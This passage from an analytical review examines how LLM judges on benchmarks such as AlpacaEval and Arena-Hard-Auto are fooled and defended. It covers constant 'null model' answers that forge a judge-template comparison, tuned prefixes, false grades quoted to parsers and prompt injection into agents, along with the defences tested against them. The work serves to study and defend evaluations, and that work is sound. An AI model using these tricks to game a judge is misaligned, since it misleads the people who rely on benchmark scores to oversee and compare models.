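When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was 0.111, more than three times as large as when it was included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient included part of the effect of length. The same can happen with any trait left out of the regression. Its effect is attributed to whatever it tends to occur with, and if it occurs mostly in one model's answers, the regression counts it as part of that model's strength.

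The list of features has grown since then. Arena's *Sentiment Control* adds the number of emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes another ranking based on human votes, which controls for length, formatting and loading time. Like the other features, loading time is something the evaluators suspected of influencing votes and could measure, though it is not a property of the text.

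Neither condition holds for a new exploit. Counting headings and bold passages would not identify a fake comparison, and the cheater can add or remove formatting at will. Adding a feature that marks whether an answer imitates the judge template would not help in a regression fitted to one submission. The feature would have the same value for every answer the null model gives, so the regression couldn't separate the feature's effect from the model's. Evaluators could estimate the effect from several cheating submissions together, but they would first need to identify the cheats, which they could then disqualify.

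One advantage of style control over AlpacaEval's correction is that LMSYS fits a single coefficient per feature for all models. One submission therefore has little influence on how much credit a short answer receives, so an attack like truncation can gain much less. A short fake answer would still receive the usual credit for being short. On Arena-Hard-Auto, the null model's uncorrected score already matched that of the best verified model, so style control would probably have put it ahead.

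Liu and colleagues' Llama model, which does write different answers to different questions, provides evidence of this limit. It invented requirements for its answers to meet, and it rivalled o3 on Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0 even with style control. The exploit relied on what the answers claimed, which none of the features measures.

Even when models aren't gaming the benchmark, a measurable trait may be a poor guide to what evaluators want to remove. LMSYS notes, for example, that explaining reasoning step by step can make an answer both longer and better. Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) similarly warn in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* that answers with positive sentiment may also tend to be good ones. In both cases, the regression may remove credit a model has earned.

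Chatbot Arena is less exposed to structured responses because its human visitors see two answers on a screen and are unlikely to mistake a counterfeit comparison for the real one. The regression does not provide this protection. When the same style control formula is applied to a language model's verdicts, it relies on a judge that can make that mistake.

### Correcting a bias and resisting manipulation

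Dubois and colleagues could fairly object that they never set out to stop these exploits. According to the PyPI documentation, "we are only controlling for length bias". They do describe the method as "robust (hard to game)", but they tested this by asking models for longer or shorter answers and truncating weak ones, and the null model doesn't contradict those results.

For ordinary models, the correction still greatly reduces the reward for wordiness and brings the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. In Klu's copy of the leaderboard from July 2024, for example, Yi-Large Preview had the highest raw win rate, at 57.5%, ahead of GPT-4o at 51.3%. After correction, Yi-Large Preview had 51.9% and GPT-4o had 57.5%.

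A regression on length removes some of the credit for the information that longer answers usually contain, as well as for length itself. Hu and colleagues pasted three copies of GPT-4 Turbo's answer together, and the judge rated the result below the original. When they asked the same model for detailed, relevant and logical answers, its raw win rate rose from 50% to 70.2%. The judge seems to reward the added information more than the added length.

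Reducing bias and resisting manipulation are different goals, and success at one says little about the other. A bias correction is successful if it reduces the typical error across the models that people normally submit. Resistance to manipulation depends on the largest error that anyone can produce on purpose, which can be written as

$$\max_{s}\;\big[\text{score}(s)-\text{human}(s)\big],$$

where $s$ ranges over all possible submissions and $\text{human}(s)$ is the win rate that human readers would give. The correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena is evidence about the typical error. The null model shows that the largest error is at least about 86 points, assuming that readers would give it nothing.

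Dropping the length correction would not solve the problem. Only two of the five leading community entries that Klu lists from the December 2024 leaderboard have a higher raw win rate than the tuned null model, so it would still rank near the top. Developers could also gain from longer answers again.

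## Screening answers and hardening the judge

A regression adjusts verdicts the judge has already given, so it can't prevent an answer from deceiving the judge. Benchmark designers can screen answers before they reach the judge, or make the judge harder to fool. Either defence has to leave honest models' scores roughly unchanged for the ranking to serve its purpose.

Zheng and colleagues tried three such defences on the handwritten null-model text, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The third, SmoothLLM, comes in three variants.

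| Defence | LC win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 59.5 |
| Perplexity filter | 76.8 | 59.5 |
| Reminder in the prompt | 62.5 | 42.6 |
| SmoothLLM, patches | 28.9 | 16.8 |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| SmoothLLM, insertions | 0.0 | 0.0 |

### Filtering out improbable text

Perplexity measures how improbable a text looks to a language model. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$ it is

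$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Random strings have higher perplexity than ordinary prose, so a filter can reject any answer above some threshold.

Zheng and colleagues calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in windows of 32 tokens, because a short burst of nonsense stands out more in a window than in the average of a long answer. They set the threshold at the highest value in the baseline model's answers so that the filter would never reject any of them.

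The handwritten text passed, and its score didn't change. This is not very surprising, since the text is plain English with common punctuation. The threshold is also generous, because one odd passage anywhere in the baseline's 805 answers is enough to raise it.

The searched version should be easier to catch because its prefix is made of random-looking tokens. Zheng and colleagues plot its perplexity but don't say whether it exceeds the threshold, and they report no win rate for it with the filter on. Their conclusion that the filter is inadequate is therefore based on the handwritten text. That evidence is sufficient, because even if the filter caught every searched prefix, a cheater could still get a 76.8% win rate with the handwritten text.

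### Reminding the judge which instruction comes first

The second defence adds the same sentence in two places in the judge's prompt, telling the judge to prioritise the first instruction. This targets the deception because the fake question always comes after the real one.

The reminder lowered the null model's raw win rate by 17 points to 42.6%, below the best verified entry's 51.3%. But the length correction raised the null model to 62.5%, above that entry's corrected score of 57.5%. A reminder takes almost no extra compute, but Zheng and colleagues give no scores for ordinary models with it in place, so its effect on comparisons between them is unknown.

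### Random character changes

SmoothLLM began as a defence against prompts designed to extract harmful output from chatbots. It randomly changes some characters in a text before the text reaches the model. This is meant to disrupt optimised strings, which work only when intact, while leaving ordinary sentences understandable. The insertion variant adds random characters, the swap variant replaces characters at scattered positions, and the patch variant replaces one continuous block.

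Insertions and swaps affecting 20% of the characters cut the null model's LC win rate to almost zero. Patches affecting the same share left it at 28.9%, probably because they damage only one block and leave the rest of the fake comparison readable.

The defence did at least as much harm to an honest model. When Zheng and colleagues changed 1.25% of the characters in GPT-4o's ordinary answers (about 25 typos in a 2,000-character answer), its win rate also fell to nearly zero. GPT-4 Turbo compared these answers with clean ones from the baseline model and apparently chose the clean ones almost every time. Zheng and colleagues call the method impractical for this reason.

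The GPT-4o result also makes the null model's zero hard to interpret. The changes may have broken the counterfeit comparison, or the judge may have been no better at detecting the text's purpose and just marked down a messy answer. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it damages only one side's answer.

Perturbing both answers would be fairer, because each would then contain about the same density of errors and the judge would have less reason to prefer the baseline. Zheng and colleagues didn't test this, so its effects can only be inferred. It would probably weaken the counterfeit comparison more than an essay, because the counterfeit depends on headings and punctuation that look exactly right. But the result for patches suggests that a damaged fake can still deceive the judge on some questions. Perturbation would also make some honest answers worse, since one changed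 character can make a number wrong or stop a program from running. Researchers would need to run the null model and several honest models of known rank through the same procedure to see whether the null model falls while the others keep their order.

### Eight defences side by side

Li, Xu and colleagues compared eight defences on one task, judging machine translations in six language directions. They tampered with deliberately poor translations and measured how often the attacks succeeded despite each defence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 59.7% of the time in all but one of the comparisons.

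They also measured how much of the judge's normal behaviour each defence preserved. For defences that reject suspicious answers, this is the share of untampered answers they accepted. For the others, it reflects how well they preserved the judge's scores for untampered answers. These measures differ slightly, so comparisons between the groups are rough.

| Defence | Attacks still succeeding (%) | Normal judging preserved (%) | Extra cost |
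|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 27.7 | 43.3 | Two perplexity calculations |
| Windowed perplexity filter | 21.7 | 40.0 | One calculation per window, plus one |
| Second model as detector | 27.3 | 66.7 | One model call per answer |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8 | 29.7 | No extra call |
| Delimiters around the answer | 61.1 | 93.4 | No extra call |
| Instructions repeated after the answer | 63.8 | 92.2 | No extra call |
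| Added warning instructions | 61.8 | 93.0 | No extra call |
| StruQ, adapted (reserved markers) | 59.8 | 84.1 | No extra call |

Re-tokenisation splits words into different tokens from the ones the judge would normally receive. For example, "comparison" might be split into three or four tokens. The letters stay the same, but a text tuned to a particular sequence of tokens no longer produces that sequence. Re-tokenisation stopped more attacks than any other method in the table, but it also did the most damage to honest judging.

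The perplexity filters here stopped over half of the successful attacks, but they also rejected more than half of the honest answers, including ordinary translations. Zheng and colleagues had a very different result with a threshold loose enough to pass everything an honest model wrote, which also let the null model through. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, but the stricter filtering here probably accounts for much of the contrast.

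Having a second language model inspect each answer gave the best compromise, although it still rejected a third of the honest answers, which on AlpacaEval would be about 268 of 805. If those counted as losses and rejections were unrelated to quality, a model with a raw win rate of 50% would drop to 33%. The rejection rate also varied widely between language directions (the standard deviation was 30 points), so some kinds of honest text would be rejected far more often than others. False alarms would do much less harm if a benchmark used the detector only to select submissions for a person to read.

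The attacks succeeded slightly more often with extra instructions than without, but the difference was well within the variation between directions. This seems at odds with the 17 points that Zheng and colleagues gained from one sentence. But their sentence named what the null model relies on, the order of two competing instructions, and a general warning may not do that. It may also matter that Li, Xu and colleagues attached their attacks to real translations.

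Li, Xu and colleagues calculate a risk score by averaging the remaining attack success and the loss of normal judging. Of the defences, the detector model has the lowest risk, at 30.3%, but having no defence would score 29.9% by the same formula, since it loses no normal judging. A leaderboard's operators might reasonably weight the two measures differently. If cheats are rare, they should give more weight to the loss of normal judging, which makes most of these defences look even worse. A stricter filter might be worth its errors if one successful cheat would discredit the whole ranking.

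### Grading again under a false reference

A more selective check tests whether the judge's verdict depends on what it should. Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) apply this check to judges that compare an answer with a known correct one, in *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*. They call an attack "blind" if the verdict, given the question and the submitted answer, is independent of the correct answer.

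The judge grades each answer twice, first against the real reference and then against a false one. For a question about the singer Nana Mouskouri's backing group, for instance, the reference might change from "The Athenians" to "Penguin". An honest correct answer should pass the first time and fail the second. If an answer passes both times, the system reports an attack.

The researchers took 100 questions from each of six datasets and prepared a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack for each question. The attack was a slightly reworded copy of the question. The table shows how many of the 600 attacks and 600 correct answers each judge accepted, first with ordinary grading alone and then with the second check added.

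| Judge | Attacks accepted: before / after | Correct answers accepted: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 599 / 1 | 591 / 591 |
| GPT-4o | 575 / 2 | 587 / 568 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 589 / 1 | 586 / 571 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 481 / 15 | 585 / 555 |
| GPT-3.5 | 371 / 127 | 541 / 524 |
| Mistral-7B | 466 / 265 | 534 / 454 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 523 / 33 | 536 / 121 |

With the OpenAI models newer than GPT-3.5, the check caught nearly every attack and wrongly rejected at most 19 correct answers. Weaker judges had trouble with it. Llama-3.1-8B rejected most attacks but also four out of five correct answers. The check adds one grading for each answer that passes the first.

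These results depend heavily on the wording of the prompts. The ordinary grading prompt told the judge to accept input that "aligns with the question", and a reworded question arguably does. That probably explains why such a weak attack worked on strong models. The prompt for the second check explicitly told the judge to accept a rephrased question, and the system then counted that acceptance as evidence of an attack. So the experiment shows that capable judges can recognise a rephrased question when told to look for one. It is weaker evidence that the check would catch an attack its designers hadn't thought of.

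The check might even miss the empty answers that reference-based judges have wrongly accepted, such as a single colon. If a judge accepts the colon because its own solution matches the reference, it would reject the colon when given a false reference. The colon would then pass the first grading and fail the second, as an honest answer does.

AlpacaEval has no reference answers to falsify, so the method doesn't carry over directly. A rough equivalent would be to pair each submitted answer with the wrong question. For example, the benchmark could present an answer about the names of US states as the response to a request for a travel blog post, and compare it with the baseline's real post. A genuine answer should lose almost every time, while the null model's text should win about as often as before. This second run would cost roughly another $10.

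This check is an extrapolation from Liu, Kondo and colleagues' idea, and it would catch only tricks that work whatever the question. It would miss answers written under tuned preambles, because they would lose under the wrong question just as honest answers do. It would probably also miss refusals that cite an invented policy, because the model fits each policy to the request.

### Retraining the judge on empty answers

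Developers can train the judge itself to recognise worthless answers instead of adding a check. Zhao and colleagues did this for judges that mark answers against a reference. They started with 160,000 existing examples of answers marked right or wrong. To make another 20,000, they had GPT-4o-mini solve problems step by step and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically only states what the solution needs to find. They labelled all of these wrong and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on the combined set. They call the resulting judges Master-RMs.

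The 7B version can be compared in stages. The false-positive rates below cover the ten content-free responses from the attack experiments, none of which appeared in the added training data. VerifyBench-Hard is a public test of how accurately judges check answers against a reference. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with people, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

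| Judge | Average false-positive rate (%) | Worst case (%) | VerifyBench-Hard accuracy (%) | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 80.2 | 0.80 |
| Trained on the 160,000 examples only | 1.1 | 11.5 | 82.5 | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B, with the 20,000 added | 0.1 | 2.9 | 84.4 | 0.90 |

Most of the fall in the average false-positive rate came from ordinary training on marked answers. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which a model in training would probably find and exploit. Neither step made the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. The larger Master-RM-32B had slightly higher false-positive rates (0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst) but was more accurate on VerifyBench-Hard, at 86.8%.

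Some of the test responses resemble the training examples. For example, a promise to solve the problem step by step is similar to a sentence announcing what the solution needs to find. But the judge also learned to reject blank spaces and punctuation marks, which look quite different from the training examples.

A similar approach for AlpacaEval would need training pairs in which one answer is a counterfeit comparison. The retrained judge would have to keep its preferences between ordinary answers, and checking that is harder than checking whether a mathematical answer is correct. The maintainers would also have to measure the new judge's correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking again.

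Some graders reject most constant answers anyway. In a test modelled on the null model, *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) replaced students' answers with fixed strings. Its rubric-based grader put over 90% of them in categories such as "irrelevant" or "contradictory". In some of the remaining cases, it read a bare word such as "solution" and filled in a correct justification from the reference. In others, it treated a claim about the answer's quality as a student's comment on their own work, and occasionally gave partial credit.

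### Several judges at once

The null model's searched prefix helped with GPT-4 Turbo but hurt with GPT-3.5, which suggests taking a majority vote among different judges. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* reports that committees of five to seven different models cut attack success to between 10.2% and 26.8%, while combinations of other defences still let 18.5% to 42.1% of attacks through. In the doctoral thesis *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Maloyan (2026) reports that an attack succeeded 73.8% of the time against one weak judge, Gemma-3-4B, and 19.3% of the time against a committee of seven.

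How much a committee helps depends on how often its members fail, and on whether they fail together. If an attack fools each of seven judges independently with probability $p$, it wins the vote with probability

$$\sum_{k=4}^{7}\binom{7}{k}p^k(1-p)^{7-k}.$$

If each of seven judges is fooled independently with probability $p$, a majority is fooled about 13% of the time for $p=0.3$ but 71% for $p=0.6$, so a committee does worse than a single judge when each judge usually fails. The judges' failures are probably not independent. In Maloyan's experiments, up to 62.6% of successful attacks on one open model also worked on another. A committee should help more against the null model's prefix than against tidy layout, which judges all tend to score higher.

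Seven judges also cost several times as much as one. An AlpacaEval run might cost $70 instead of $10, which is affordable for a leaderboard entry but less so for quick checks during development.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows about a defence can prepare for it, but none of the experiments behind these figures gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and a chance to redesign the attack around it. Zheng and colleagues ran the same handwritten text through each of their three defences. Zhao and colleagues tested a fixed list of ten responses, and Liu, Kondo and colleagues tested a single kind of attack. Maloyan calls the attack in the thesis "adaptive" because an evolutionary search keeps altering the text, not because the attacker has learned how the committee works. Li, Xu and colleagues say they left attackers who know the defence for future work,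 and that the question matters most for deployed systems with fixed defences.

If AlpacaEval published its defences along with the rest of its code, cheaters could design attacks around them. The perplexity filter would be especially weak, because a random search could discard every change that pushes the text over the known threshold, and the handwritten text is already under it. A known committee of judges would be harder to beat, because the cheater would need one text that works on most of them, but the search could add up its losses over judges as it already does over questions. Retraining the judge leaves no threshold to aim for, but a cheater who can query the retrained judge can still search for text it accepts.

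The nearest thing to a test is a case study by Li, Xu and colleagues of PAI-Judge, a commercial grading service from Alibaba Cloud. Standard attacks barely changed its scores. The researchers then had a language model repeatedly revise a flawed answer, guided only by the scores the service returned, but this didn't reliably raise them either. When they also added long, irrelevant text to the end, the overall score for the same flawed answer ranged from about 4 to 8 out of 10, depending on the length of the addition. On a second version of the service, it ranged from about 1 to 8. This was a single example, and nobody outside the company knows which defences were running, but it shows that resistance to standard attacks can disappear when someone tailors an attack to a particular system.

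## Changing the template and checking submissions

The null model's text imitates the judge template, which AlpacaEval publishes. A benchmark could keep its template secret, reword it, or change its markers at random for every comparison. Keeping the template secret hides the whole prompt, but only until someone leaks it or works it out. Rewording it changes the sentences but not the markers. If the markers are random, the benchmark can still publish its method, because a cheater can't know which markers the next comparison will use.

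### Secret and reworded templates

Zheng and colleagues tested a scenario in which a benchmark publishes only paraphrases of its template and judges with the original. They had ChatGPT rewrite AlpacaEval's template four times, ran the random search on the rewrites, and then tried the resulting text on the official template, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as judge. The text reached an LC win rate of 92.1%. A search on the official template had reached 95.4%, so hiding the template lowered the cheater's win rate by about three points.

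However, ChatGPT rephrased the sentences that explain the task but kept the official section markers, field names and answer labels in all four versions, so anyone who copied the layout of a rewrite would also have copied the official layout. The test shows that new wording is a poor defence, but it provides little evidence about templates with a secret or random layout.

The experiment also used Llama-3-8B as the judge. The handwritten counterfeit comparison scored only 2.9% with that judge, so the searched prefix must account for nearly all of the 92.1%. This doesn't show whether the counterfeit would still work on GPT-4 Turbo if the cheater didn't know the template's layout. The closest evidence is that weaker imitations of the template did far worse with GPT-4 Turbo than the full imitation. A cheater who had to guess the layout might do no better.

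A secret layout could therefore help while it stays secret, but the maintainers would have to run AlpacaEval's judge for everyone, whereas developers now run it themselves. Outsiders also couldn't inspect the prompt for faults. If the judge explains its choices, as Arena-Hard-Auto's does, published verdicts might reveal the layout.

### Random markers

Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, describe a defence for agents, programs in which a language model acts on a user's behalf. For each request, the software draws a pair of markers from a list, puts them around the untrusted text and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. An attacker who knows the whole list still has to guess the pair. If the list has $n$ pairs, and an attack with the wrong guess succeeds with average probability $\bar p$, the overall chance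 of success is

$$P=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,\bar p .$$

With 100 pairs and $\bar p = 5\%$, the attack succeeds 5.95% of the time. Lucky guesses contribute only one percentage point of that, so a longer list would hardly help. The rest comes from the model accepting a wrong marker as the end of the untrusted text.

Wang and colleagues ran 1,200 attacks on an agent that summarises text. Between 1.8% and 8.2% succeeded, depending on the model. Long markers with explicit labels for the beginning and end worked best, and emoji worked poorly.

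Guessing would help a null model even less, because it gives the same text for every question. If AlpacaEval drew a new pair for each question from a list of 100, a text built around one pair would match on only about eight of the 805 questions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports a related test on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks hide a forged record inside a genuine one, much as the null model hides a forged comparison inside its answer. The researchers added a random six-character suffix to every field name and told the model to trust only fields that had it. The attacks' success rate fell from 31–43% to 0–3%. Accuracy on harmless records changed by less than a point for the OpenAI and Google models but dropped five to seven for the two Claude models.

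The instruction to check suffixes may explain more of this success than unpredictability does, because the attack success rate stayed at or below 3% even when the attacker had the correct suffix. The defence was weaker in complete agent tasks, where it lowered the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. The attacks that still succeeded added a forged item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a set of transactions to total. A judge could make a similar mistake with forged answers.

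Searches found no study that randomises markers or layout for a benchmark judge. Li, Xu and colleagues tested fixed delimiters on judges and saw no benefit, even though their attacks weren't tuned to those delimiters. Marking where an answer ends evidently doesn't guarantee that the judge will treat it as ending there. Random markers also wouldn't affect answers that score well without imitating the template, such as those written under tuned preambles.

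### Choosing a more robust template

Even the choice of fixed template can matter a great deal. Li, Xu and colleagues compared three existing templates and one of their own. The table shows how often each judge failed to choose a good translation over a poor one that had a fake-completion attack attached. The figures include any mistakes the judge would have made without the attack.

| Judge | Plain template (%) | Arena-Hard-Auto's (%) | Google's (%) | Optimised template (%) |
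|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 12.9 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.0 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.5 | 96.3 | 49.2 | 14.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.7 | 0.0 | 73.3 | 1.7 |

The researchers built their own template from Arena-Hard-Auto's, which they divided into six parts, including the judge's role, the criteria and the instruction that the judge write its own answer first. For each part in turn, they tried alternatives while keeping the others fixed and chose the version that let the fewest attacks through. They repeated this three times, using only OpenChat-3.5 as the judge and only Chinese–English translation.

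According to the paper, the optimised template consistently outperforms existing ones. Here it does so for Qwen and Mistral, with a large gain for Mistral. But OpenChat, the judge used for the optimisation, failed more often with it than with any of the other three templates. The evaluation also covered other language directions, which may partly explain this.

No existing template was best for every judge, so a benchmark that changes its judge should test its template again. This applies to the studies that now run AlpacaEval with GPT-4o. The attack also stayed the same while the templates changed, but if a benchmark published its most robust template, cheaters could tune their texts to it.

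A template can also present more than two answers. When OpenChat judged text and code summaries, the tampered answer generally came first less often as the number of answers rose from two to ten, with the largest drop from two to three. Part of this decline is expected because any one answer is less likely to come first in a larger group.

### Putting answers in separate messages

Chat models receive their input as messages with different roles. System messages contain the developer's instructions, user messages contain requests, and tool messages contain data returned by a program such as a search engine. Under OpenAI's published rules, instructions in tool messages have no authority. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (Gros and Gleave, 2026) tests whether judges are harder to fool when the untrusted answer is presented as the result of an invented tool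 call.

The researchers used three language models to write the attacks. Each search ran for seven rounds, in which the attacking model proposed a text, was given the rate at which it fooled the judge on 20 questions, and revised it. The researchers then tested the best text on 60 new questions. The text had to be the same for every question, so each attack was in effect a null model.

The pairwise test used questions from Arena-Hard-Auto 2.0 and paired the constant text with answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows how often the text won outright, averaged over 18 searches. "Warning" means the prompt also included an instruction to the judge not to trust the answers.

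| Judge | One user message (%) | System and user (%) | System and user, warning (%) | Tool message (%) | Tool message, warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 9 | 4 | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-flash | 7 | 4 | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 14 | 19 | 53 | 51 |

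Tool messages didn't clearly help any of these judges. In 21 pairwise comparisons between layouts with and without them, tool messages clearly increased successful attacks in seven and clearly reduced them in none. Over all three tasks in the study, they made results worse in 29 of 60 comparisons and better in one. They also disturbed Qwen3-8B's judgements when there was no attack. When it compared o3-mini with a weaker model, it preferred the weaker model 16% of the time with system and user messages and 33% with a tool message.

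The clearest harm came when judges marked mathematics answers against a reference. GPT-5.4 accepted the constant text 28% of the time in a single user message and 60% in a tool message. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to treat tool results as facts, because search results and program outputs are usually reliable. A text claiming that an earlier check has approved the answer may then seem more credible in a tool message. A warning lowered GPT-5.4's rate to 2% with system and user messages, but the rate with a tool message was 63% even with a warning.

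The pairwise results are still the best available evidence on how recent judges treat constant texts. Without tool messages, six of the seven judges preferred the constant text less than 10% of the time. Random answer order probably helped, because a text that always pushes the judge towards one label can win at most half of its comparisons. When the researchers told the attacking models that their text would always come second, the text's success rate against GPT-5.4-mini with a warning rose from 3% to 42%.

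Zheng and colleagues' text avoids that limit by exploiting a different error in each position. Gros and Gleave's attackers also had far fewer chances to improve their texts, with 140 trial verdicts per search against at least 3,840 for the AlpacaEval null model. A cheater would submit the best text from many searches, so an average understates the risk.

The same study found a weakness in MT-Bench's code, which takes the first bracketed number in the judge's reply as the grade. If the judge quotes a false grade from the submitted answer before giving its own low one, the code records the false grade. Gros and Gleave repeated the searches with code that takes the last number instead. With everything in one user message, the share of constant texts that scored at least 5 out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge fell from 81% to 1%.

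### What verification would catch

AlpacaEval's maintainers verify results only for models in the top five of the leaderboard, because they lack the resources to check every entry. According to the documentation on PyPI, developers must ask for verification and explain why their model should have it. They then provide a script that runs without a local GPU, along with temporary access keys for the model and the judge. A maintainer runs the script and replaces the community result with the new one. The maintainers don't evaluate the same model twice.

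The 21-point gap between the best community entry (78.5% LC) and the best verified entry (57.5%) doesn't by itself prove cheating. Some developers may never have asked for verification or had a convenient way to host their model. There may also be many more community entries, which would make a higher top score likely. A successful rerun would show that the community entry's score was reproducible, but not that human readers would agree with it.

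The table gives the likely result of three checks for different kinds of manipulation. It assumes that the maintainer runs the script without studying it, and that the organisers run the judge themselves when the questions are secret.

| Manipulation | Rerunning the model | Reading the answers | Secret questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the judge's verdicts | Catches it | Misses it | Prevent it |
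| Truncating answers that lost | Catches it if done by hand | Catches it | Prevent it |
| Null model | Misses it | Catches it | Don't prevent it |
| Tuned preambles | Misses it | Misses it | Don't prevent it |
| Training on the test questions | Misses it | Misses it | Prevent it |

A rerun confirms that the submitted system produced the answers and that the judge gave those verdicts. A null model passes this check easily because it produces the same text every time. A maintainer who opened the script would notice a null model, but might not notice a tuned preamble if the script only sends questions to the developer's own server.

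### Secret questions and public answers

Keeping the questions secret prevents only manipulation that depends on knowing the test. A developer can't train on questions they haven't seen, or truncate the losing answers without knowing which ones lost. The null model doesn't need this information, because its text contains an instruction for the judge to disregard the question.

Keeping the questions secret also conflicts with AlpacaEval's practice of publishing every entry's answers, because full answers reveal much of the questions' content. One compromise would be to use each set of questions for a limited time and then publish it with all the answers.

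Publishing the answers helps only if someone reads them. A single answer might expose a null model, but a cheater could add a trick to only some answers. If a tenth of the answers contain an obvious trick, a random sample of 20 has about an 88% chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred does, the chance is about 18%. Such a rare trick could add at most about one percentage point to the raw win rate, although that is sometimes enough to change which training method scores higher.

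### Human comparisons and second judges

Readers can't spot tuned preambles by looking for strange text, as Alazraki and colleagues' experts showed. But a benchmark's maintainers can ask people which answer they prefer, without telling them which model wrote each one, and compare the resulting win rate with the judge's. With 400 comparisons, the margin of error is about five points either way. Those comparisons would cost $120 at the rate AlpacaEval's project paid its annotators. Twenty comparisons should be enough to expose a null model.

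Smaller gaps between human and judge ratings are harder to interpret because the ratings also differ for models that aren't gaming the benchmark. Auditors should therefore compare the gap for a suspicious entry with the gaps for models that the organisers trust. They should also choose human raters carefully, since crowd-workers may favour long answers and lists, as the judge does.

A second judge is cheaper than human readers, and the organisers could choose it after the submission deadline so that nobody could tune a text to it. The null model's searched prefix would probably fail with a second judge, as it did when the judge changed to GPT-3.5, but other attacks might still succeed. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes JudgeDeceiver, the gradient-based attack by Shi and colleagues. Texts tuned on Llama-3-8B succeeded 88% of the time against Claude 3 Sonnet and 79% against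 GPT-4. A large drop in score under a second judge is therefore a good reason to look more closely at an entry, but a stable score doesn't show that the entry is honest.

### Null models as a routine control

Benchmark maintainers could also run null models to check their own benchmarks. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related test in which the judge compares two identical answers and should declare a tie. The title refers to the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

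Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but chose a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. A test that used only ordinary text would have missed this behavior, which is also relevant to the null model because its counterfeit comparison contains two empty answers.

A judge that always declared a tie would pass such a test without being useful, so Usami and colleagues also measured how often judges chose the better of two different answers. On 102 questions, Qwen2.5-32B never favored one of two identical answers under either of two prompts. When the answers differed, it chose the better one 82.4% of the time with a neutral prompt but only 58.8% with a stricter one, counting ties as failures.

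As a control, AlpacaEval's maintainers could run several constant texts whenever they change the judge or template, and publish the scores beside the leaderboard. Simple texts would not be enough, since GPT-4 Turbo easily rejected the persuasive ones that Zheng and colleagues tried first. The set should also include a counterfeit comparison adapted to the current template and texts from a new automated search, which is cheap at AlpacaEval's prices.
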